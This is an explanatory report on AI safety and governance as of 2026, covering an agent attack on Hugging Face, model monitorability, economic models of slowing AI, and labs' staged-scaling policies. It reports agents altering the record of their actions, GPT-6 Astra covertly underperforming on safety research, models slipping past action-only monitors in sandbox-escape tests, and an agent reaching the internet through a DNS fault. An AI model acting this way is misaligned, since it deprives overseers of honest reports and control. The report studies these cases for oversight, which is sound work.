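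Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. The investigation did not test this forecast. Researchers who studied the incident think that better security controls alone would not prevent a repeat, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

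### Overseeing stronger models

The investigators could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face because the agents had written out their reasoning. The agents tried to alter the record of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning. Developers rely on this written reasoning to monitor models, and it is becoming less dependable.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The models were following instructions, so the experiment measured ability rather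 than inclination, and real sandboxes should be stronger. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning for monitoring models.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could eventually provide an alternative. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team would move away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and focus on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

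Anthropic's models are gaining 29 points a year on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that pace, they would gain about 44 points in the eighteen months before some of this work paid off. On the public index, GPT-6 Astra scores 40 points higher than GPT-4, a gain that took three and a half years. The two versions of the index are not exactly comparable, but interpretability researchers would clearly have to design tools for models very different from the ones they can study today.

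*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automated screening for chemical and biological dangers, which it had not noticed earlier. It already had a screening method but was not applying it fully, so better research would not have fixed the problem.

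Some AI company employees think safety work is already behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most capable internal models. Some want to reserve future models for internal use, and others question whether to train new ones at all. An anonymous account can't show how common these views are. Keeping a model inside the company would still leave it available for capability research, so the next model might arrive just as soon.

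### Letting AI do safety research

AI could help safety work catch up. At Anthropic, AI agents acting as alignment researchers reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers (Chen Yueh-Han et al., *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026).

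The result is encouraging because a company can run many such agents at once. But it depends on a good measure of the failure, so that an agent can try a method, check the score and try again. Nobody can yet score a failure that has gone unnoticed, and a method that works on a small model may not work on a frontier one.

Choosing what to research is harder to automate. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would match at least 60% of the labels about 4% of the time, so even the best model may have had little skill. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it. This kind of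 judgment apparently had not improved, even though general capability had.

Developers also have to trust the AI that does the research. OpenAI staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capability research. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model completed about 10% of the graded items on the safety tasks and about 16% on the capability tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

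The model performed worse when its reasoning contained ethical doubts, and a cautious person might also refuse some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, so the gap does not show that the model opposes safety. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. But the model did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it. The risk is that a safety team could conclude that a promising method doesn't work when the model had not tried hard enough. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

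If AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, safety researchers have less calendar time for each new model but get the same amount done. Safety work falls behind if AI helps more with capability research. That seems likely at present, because capability research has more tasks that can be scored automatically, while safety research depends more on judgment. Safety work also includes human review and public debate, which AI can't speed up much without reducing what people contribute.

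### What an extra year would buy

Amodei thinks extra time for alignment research would be much more useful now than in 2023, when such research was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act as agents and deceive people, so researchers can learn far more from them. He believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and used it for alignment research, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

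Research from 2026 supports part of this argument. In 2023, nobody could have studied a conspiracy among 1,200 agents. Nor could anyone have noticed that a model did worse on safety research, because models could hardly do research at all. But if researchers always learn more from stronger models, the best time to slow down would be later still. Amodei's case for acting now therefore also depends on his belief that dangerous capabilities could arrive within a year.

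Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want AI development slowed for many years. They don't expect researchers to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even with help from AI, and they call AI companies' plans for using that help "nebulous."

Part of the disagreement is about how safe is safe enough. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% and each extra year of safety work halves it. Two years would reduce the chance to 5%, a great reduction, but getting below 1% would take five years. Amodei promised only a great reduction in a September essay, but wrote in November that with the right choices developers could make the risks "very small." The AI Futures Project disputes the November claim.

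The two sides also disagree about how much researchers can learn from today's models about much stronger ones. Amodei's estimate is plausible if most of those lessons still apply to the stronger models. A new problem appeared between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the developer could not fully explain it, which is a bad sign. Anthropic's agents reduced ten failures, which would be better evidence for Amodei's estimate if the same methods worked on frontier models and kept working on their successors.

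## The trade-off between speed and risk

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much an extra year would improve safety. Economists and philosophers have modeled the choice of whether to delay by comparing the danger that waiting could remove with the danger and lost benefits of waiting. In most of these models, slowing down is worthwhile only if people use the time to reduce the risk or learn about it. The best length of delay depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured, and on whether future generations count.

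### How monthly risks add up

The hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In this research, the catastrophe is usually an irreversible loss of human control over AI. If the hazard rate is 1% a month, the chance of getting through a year safely is 0.99^12, or about 89%, which leaves about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Adding the twelve monthly risks gives 12%, which is slightly too high because the catastrophe can happen only once.

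When the hazard changes from month to month, analysts add it up into a cumulative hazard, *H*, and convert the total into a probability:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−*H*)

A cumulative hazard (*H*) of 0.12 gives a probability of 11%, as above. A probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39, because e^(−1.39) is about 0.25. Halving that hazard reduces the probability only to 50%, and halving it again, to 29%. When the risk is small, halving the hazard nearly halves the probability, for example from 5% to 2.5%.

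### Why going slowly can add danger

Gan, whose equation for the pace of AI development includes AI's help with research, divides the hazard into two parts. "State hazard" builds up with time, because each month that a dangerous model is in use gives it another chance to act against its developers' intentions. "Step hazard" comes with each advance, because nobody yet knows how a stronger model will behave. It depends on how far capability rises, regardless of how long that takes.

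Suppose an advance takes five months, during which existing models carry a state hazard of 0.02 a month, and the advance itself adds a step hazard of 0.10. The cumulative hazard is 0.20, which gives an 18% chance of catastrophe. At half the speed, the state hazard lasts ten months, so the cumulative hazard rises to 0.30 and the chance of catastrophe to 26%. If safety researchers used the extra time to halve both hazards throughout, the cumulative hazard would be 0.15 and the chance of catastrophe 14%.

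The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner use the same division in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026). According to Gan, they show that faster technological progress can lower total risk when standing still is unsafe. They treat technology as a single path that society follows faster or slower, which leaves out the choice to build safety before capability. Their result could also fail if moving faster is itself dangerous. For example, if doubling the speed quadruples the monthly step hazard, the advance takes half as long but its total step hazard doubles.

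In Gan's scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If safety research achieved nothing, a limit on research compute that delayed the final model by a year would raise that chance by 5.4 percentage points. Under the same assumption, a 12-month pause at the start would lower it by 4.7 points. The first model is nearly harmless, so waiting with it adds little danger, and compute keeps growing during the pause, so the developer later gets through the most dangerous levels faster. The same pause would raise the risk if it began after about month 13. The benefit of the early pause also disappears if rushing through those levels makes each step more dangerous, which is the usual worry about an overhang.

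### A risk limit and a deadline

Gan's scenario is the 18-month period described earlier, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. A regulator wants to promise that the hazard will not exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three frontier companies. It also wants to promise that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up.

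Safety research produces knowledge that reduces the hazard of every later model by the same proportion. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how quickly that knowledge accumulates:

1. With no safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it that far takes 5.8 halvings.
2. If all compute went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months. The full reduction would take 17.2 months.
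3. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the 18 months at full speed and the 12 months of delay.
4. Safety research can therefore be less productive than Gan assumes, but not below 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57 of the assumed value.

Below 0.57, no policy can meet both limits, so the regulator would have to accept more danger or a longer delay. Even 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation assumes that all compute goes to safety and none to building the final model.

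Extra compute speeds up safety research much less than proportionally. At the usual 5% share of compute, each halving takes eight months, and using 20 times as much compute makes the research only 2.7 times as fast. Gan assumes that researchers can learn half of what they need without dedicated compute, by studying models already in use, and that extra compute has diminishing returns for the other half.

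### Learn, then replay

Gan proposes a policy that fulfills both promises when productivity is at least 0.69. For the first 12 months, the developer stops capability research and uses all its compute for safety. It then follows its original development path, reaching each level of capability exactly a year late.

The replay takes a small share of the developer's compute because that compute quadruples during the year of learning. Capability research originally used 50% of it. A year later, the same number of chips makes up only 12.5%, and the other 87.5% can continue to go to safety research. Customers get no service until month 30.

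If the productivity of safety research is 0.69, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed with the productivity Gan assumes. Customers lose all AI services for two years, but only 13% of the value of five years of service, because usage and quality grow so much by the end. If safety research were as productive as Gan assumes, the risk under this policy would be 2%. A less restrictive version would then be possible, with seven and a half months of learning and some service throughout the replay. Customers would lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service, and the risk would be 8%.

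The ceiling alone would provide much less protection. A developer that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would accumulate a hazard of 1.48, or a 77% chance of catastrophe. Learning first works because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of the period. If safety research were only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, a developer that simply slowed down to stay under the ceiling would have to delay by more than four years. In Gan's simulation, this raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 95%, because a modest hazard lasts for so long.

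Whether one more month of delay helps depends on a simple comparison:

benefit of a month = (fraction of hazard removed × hazard still ahead) − hazard while waiting

At the start of the scenario, the benefit is about 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or 0.117 of cumulative hazard saved. It becomes negative around month 16. By then the existing model is dangerous to keep running, and little hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce.

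Learning early is best only if the lessons still apply to stronger models. If half the knowledge became useless by the end of the climb, while safety research became three times as productive, the best time to start a year's pause would be month 9, when it would cut the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45. This fits Amodei's view that safety researchers learn more from stronger models, but the gain from waiting is small. Losing half the knowledge matters more for the regulator's promises, because learn-then-replay would then work only if safety research were slightly more productive than Gan assumes.

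### Judgments behind the numbers

Most of the important inputs to Gan's scenario are judgments.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the climb at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Chance under strict safety-case rules | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment, which Gan treats as the effect of a 12-month pause |
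| Time a rival needs to catch up | About a year | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Division of hazard | Half state, half step | Gan's assumption |
| Use of compute | 50% capability, 5% safety, 45% customers | Gan's assumption |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every six months | Illustration, similar to the recent growth in Anthropic's compute spending |

Gan infers the rate of safety research by working out how fast it would have to progress for a year's pause to cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The 0.57 is a fraction of that rate, which is based on a guess.

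Others put the danger lower. Gan cites forecasters who gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. The 0.57 and 0.69 thresholds stay the same under these probabilities, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. At 25%, the ceiling is about 0.010 a month instead of 0.049.

A slower, 36-month climb would lower the thresholds to 0.50 and 0.59. Learn-then-replay would lose far more, 43% of services over five years, because customers would get nothing for four years.

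The general argument is more reliable than the numbers. A strict risk limit requires a certain amount of safety knowledge, and a deadline limits the time to acquire it. A regulator cannot guarantee that both the risk limit and the deadline will be met without evidence that safety research can produce that knowledge in time.

### Who should give up the compute?

A developer can get more compute for safety work by taking it from customers or from capability research. In a companion paper, Gan compares these two sources for a case where a regulator limits the total loss of customer services to about two months' worth.

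If the extra compute for safety research comes from customers and capability research continues at full speed, raising safety's share from 5% to a constant 14.8% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of that compute early cuts it to 51%, with safety's share starting at over a third of all compute and returning to 5% around month 15. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the same schedule cuts it to 14%. Safety research is more worthwhile early because it protects against nearly all the hazard still to come, and because customers lose less while the models are weaker and there is less compute to serve them.

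Taking compute from capability research cuts the hazard 25% more per unit, since safety researchers get more time before each new model. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the end of the climb in capability, when the chips used for capability research can be used to serve them.

The better source of compute depends mostly on how many of those chips customers could use. If customers could use all of them, finishing late would mean a large loss, and customers should give up the compute. If customers could use none, capability research should give up some too. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5% after the climb.

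Capability research becomes a better source of compute than customers if it uses more than about 64% of compute to begin with, because cutting a large program by a small amount causes little delay. Anthropic may be above that level. About 73% of its compute spending goes to things other than serving paying customers, though that share also covers free users and internal work. Capability research also becomes the better source if the regulator allows a much larger loss of services, because customers would by then have little compute left to give up.

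In Gan's main case, the choice of source matters less than the timing. Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

### What delay costs

About 62 million people die each year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligent AI could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing aging. If he is right, the year of delay in Gan's scenario could lead to tens of millions more deaths. People who are old, sick or poor would be hurt the most, because they have the most to gain from such AI and are the most likely to die before it arrives.

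The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Going without superintelligence would also leave the world exposed to wars, engineered diseases and other dangers that it might help prevent. He thinks weaker AI would be a poor substitute because new medicines need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world.

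Delay would also hold back growth and knowledge. Suppose advanced AI raised economic growth from 3% to 10% a year. A one-year delay would leave income about 6% lower in every later year. Discoveries, and whatever people built on them, would also arrive a year late.

Greater benefits do not always justify moving faster, since a catastrophe would forfeit them permanently. Bostrom finds that the best date to launch superintelligence is almost the same whether it would make life thousands of times better or bring a more modest improvement, because once the benefits are large enough, living to receive them matters most.

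### How long would existing people want to wait?

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch immediately or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

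This holds for any risk of death below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom notes that the risk could also mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, the formula would favor killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since the average would be 42 years (3% of 1,400). Most people would find that monstrous, which suggests that average life expectancy leaves out much of what they care about. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the calculation as one component of a fuller ethical view.

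The choice is different if developers can wait for safety research. Each year of waiting reduces the risk of the launch, but some people die before it happens. Bostrom's formula for the best wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate with it (1/1,400). If the expression in the brackets is below 1, the best choice is to launch immediately. The formula gives these results:

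| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 75% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 7.9 years | 20% or 69% |
| 10% | 8 months | 13.2 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.5 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

The longest waits are justified when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile.

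This method supports more delay than its 97% limit suggests. When the risk is 75%, waiting another year is worthwhile if safety work would reduce the risk by even half a percentage point. When the risk is 5%, the reduction would have to be about 2.3 points, or nearly half of the risk. The AI Futures Project judges that strict rules could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this cut as the effect of a year's pause, and on that assumption Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of almost five years. Someone who cares only about people alive today can therefore still want a long slowdown, if they think the danger is high and safety research works.

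In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom is much more pessimistic about the risk. He is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, and calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom's more detailed models divide the wait into the years before developers have a system capable of superintelligence and a pause before they use it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after such a system exists, when researchers can test the system itself and use its help. The best pause therefore often lasts months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." Moving quickly at first can be worthwhile if it leaves more time for the pause.

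That advice depends on developers being able to stop at the right moment. It is less suitable if the system is already dangerous while developers study it, as the AI systems are near the end of Gan's scenario. Tests help in Bostrom's models because developers can launch sooner after good results and wait longer after bad ones. But he assumes the tests can only roughly separate terrible systems from better ones, and that the people in charge act on the results.

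### When future generations count

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. Someone who wants humanity to survive for as long as possible would worry less about the people who die each year and more about events that could end humanity. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk of such events. According to Bostrom, the best time to launch in Binder's model is when safety is improving only as fast as the background risk accumulates.

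For example, suppose other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. If the risk from AI starts at 75% and falls by half each year, the best wait is nine years, twice as long as it would be if only existing people counted. If the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 42 years, compared with 13 if only existing people counted. A higher risk from other dangers would shorten the wait.

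Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that it would be rational for selfish people who want to survive to accept even greater risks. Better safety techniques could then encourage these people to launch AI sooner, which might offset some of the protection.

Economists more often weigh survival against income. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how long society should use AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom reports that the answer is extremely sensitive to how quickly extra income becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

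In a simple model, AI raises income by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their annual spending. Society can stop AI development at any time and keep the gains. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, society should continue for 40 years, accepting a 33% total risk of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

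Jones finds that society should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces death rates. People would then be accepting the risk in exchange for longer lives as well as more money, and extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra income.

Growth can also pay for protection. In an earlier model, Aschenbrenner describes a "time of perils," in which society is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could raise the danger for a while but shorten this period. That only helps if people spend enough of their new wealth on safety and the growth itself doesn't create a danger too large to survive.

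### Speed limits that adapt

A slower pace can also give society time to discover how dangerous a technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about harms as time passes. The economist Joshua Gans reports that gradual adoption is best in their model. Gans instead assumes that people learn about harms by using the technology, and he finds that this generally favors faster adoption.

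Both kinds of learning mattered in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI discovered the problem by running agents, and investigators then needed time to understand it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two in one model. They assume that a company cannot undo an advance and that it is more willing to gamble than society is, because it receives more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. In the model, the regulator does not know exactly how eager the company is or what the company has privately learned.

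Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and adjusts later caps as evidence arrives. The company may go slower without a penalty.

The cap gives society the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows. If the company goes as fast as the cap allows, society gets the pace the regulator would have chosen. If an eager company goes slower, it probably has private reasons to fear bad news, and its caution benefits society too. The regulator therefore doesn't need to find out what the company knows.

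An adaptive speed limit is also easier to keep than other promises. A regulator might threaten a severe penalty and then back down once a company has built something valuable. Under the speed limit, the regulator has no reason to back down, because the cap is always what it wants given the current evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy with the same worst-case guarantee has this property, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. The result still holds if people can also make the technology less harmful over time.

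Policies that ignore the worst case can fail badly. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a forerunner of this work, the most damage occurs when bad news arrives just slowly enough to keep the developer mildly optimistic. The developer then keeps going at every stage, and under some policies the resulting losses to society can be unlimited.

A speed limit can be worthwhile even without a catastrophe. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) compares gradual adoption of AI with instant adoption, which causes all the displacement at once. Some gradual pace is better whenever the gains from the technology are below a certain threshold. Above that threshold, the benefits of adopting it instantly outweigh the cost of adjusting.

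The case for an adaptive speed limit is weaker if mistakes are easy to reverse, or if a company is more cautious than society would like, since a cap cannot make the company go faster. The guarantee covers the worst case, so another policy could do better on average. A cap on a few months' progress would also be very hard to enforce with a measure as imprecise as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

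## Staged scaling and safety tests

Staged scaling lets a developer move as fast as it likes until a model reaches a dangerous capability. The developer must then show that its safeguards are adequate before going further. A speed limit, by contrast, slows a developer whether or not its next model is dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have staged scaling policies. Each company sets its own conditions and decides whether it has met them, and each policy allows the company to continue if rivals do not hold back.

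### From a dangerous capability to a stop

Anthropic's rules on chemical and biological weapons show the usual cycle:

1. The developer names a dangerous capability, in this case helping people make such weapons.
2. It sets a threshold. A model crosses Anthropic's if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
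3. It tests new models for the capability. Testers have to try about as hard as a real attacker would, since a half-hearted attempt can make a dangerous model look harmless.
4. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Anthropic's include filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and protection against theft of the model.
5. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer stops.

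Stopping can mean holding back a release or halting development. A rule that covered only releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models involved.

Developers first tried to specify their tests in advance. Anthropic's best tests changed too often for this, so since October 2024 it has instead required an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold. Such an argument resembles a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

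Safety cases become harder to write as models improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why with the example of a model that secretly sabotages its developer's work. The developer of a weak model only has to show that the model is incapable of serious sabotage. Once a model is capable of it, the developer has to show that monitoring would catch the sabotage or that the model has no tendency to deceive. When AI does much of the research behind the safety case, the developer also has to consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence.

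### How Anthropic's promise to stop changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, described rising levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The next few versions kept this promise but loosened some of the rules around it. In October 2024, Anthropic allowed six months of improvements between full assessments instead of three. It also dropped a rule that called for a sixfold buffer, because the science of testing was not yet advanced enough to show how large a buffer should be. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically, because Anthropic had decided that this ability was less dangerous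 than it first thought, at least at the level it had chosen as the trigger.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. That spring, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed a model to be released only if it was far below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

The February 2026 version was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

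Anthropic now promises to delay development in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

- **Anthropic is well ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
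- **Its competitors are safe.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a company would be most tempted to cut corners. Judging by the short leads at the frontier and the Future of Life Institute's low safety grades, neither promise is likely to apply today. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but that does not commit it to doing so.

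In return, Anthropic discloses more under the new policy. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and has to acknowledge significant risks from its models even if rivals' models add more risk. It must also obtain an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their disagreements. This makes it easier for outsiders to object to a decision, though they still cannot block it.

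### The trigger for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research matters most for the pace of AI development. It has also been hard to define, and the company revised it in both April and July 2026. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
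- Progress has doubled, AI's research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster acceleration.

Doubled progress means two years' worth in one year. For example, if effective compute normally grew ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). To count as doubled, progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research.

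METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is too uncertain to show whether the company has passed the twofold threshold, and METR was only guessing how much of the speed-up came from AI. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final judgment.

The July revision also clarified that the threshold depends on the overall rate of progress. If AI makes research twice as productive while the remaining problems become twice as hard, overall progress stays the same and the threshold is not crossed, even though the company would move at half the speed without AI. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement. It doesn't cover the danger of a company relying heavily on AI that might sabotage its work, but Anthropic has a separate threshold for that.

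When a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security projects, keep and analyze records of all its critical AI development, and test its models systematically for misalignment. It does not plan to stop automatically. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor its own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that training has not given the model dangerous goals.

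### OpenAI's thresholds and stages

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* rated several types of risk on a scorecard. Its 2025 successor, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, reduced the levels to two, "High" and "Critical", and applied them to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, and OpenAI also requires safeguards during its development, even if it never plans to release the model.

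OpenAI first used the Critical level in 2026. On August 18, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* early evidence that its Astra model might reach that level for cybersecurity, and it confirmed this two weeks later in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

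Here the threshold led to stronger protection. But Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, so the models that attacked Hugging Face in July had not reached it in OpenAI's judgment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the main model in the attack was a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds of agents working together caused serious harm with a model below the top threshold, so tests of a single agent may miss what a large group can do.

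OpenAI now wants safety checks to begin earlier. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star." It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected behavior.

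In November, OpenAI described a three-stage system in which a model undergoes a safety review before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence is too weak.

Before staff use a model, its alignment tests include replaying records of real programming sessions. These tests matter because isolation protects less once staff start using the model, which can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Outsiders examine the most capable models before release, and OpenAI later looks for suspicious patterns across customers' accounts.

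A case from September shows why a review cannot replace monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞, an OpenAI agent in training found a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the work for another two and a half hours. The company then paused its most advanced training for eleven days, and it now stops such work automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

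### Who decides, and what rivals can change

Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It sets "Critical Capability Levels" for several dangers, including AI that speeds up AI research. When a model reaches one, an internal body reviews the safety case before general release. In September 2025, the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate research.

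| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main triggers | Help with weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | High or Critical capability in one of three fields | Critical Capability Levels |
| What a trigger requires | Planned safeguards and public risk analysis | Safeguards before release, or during development if Critical | Safety case before release, and before some internal use |
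| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a safety group | Internal governance body |
| Effect of rivals | Promises to delay apply only in certain competitive situations | May adjust requirements if a rival releases a risky system without similar safeguards | Some safeguards may depend on others adopting them |

Boards have some influence. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees decisions by the company's leaders. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the Risk Report if the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks.

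OpenAI's condition about rivals is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI's requirements apply until a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Even then, OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have changed, announce any adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only when the company has good evidence about its rivals. If neither company knew what its rivals were doing, OpenAI would still be bound by its requirements, but Anthropic would be free to continue.

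OpenAI can also change its requirements. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of its framework.

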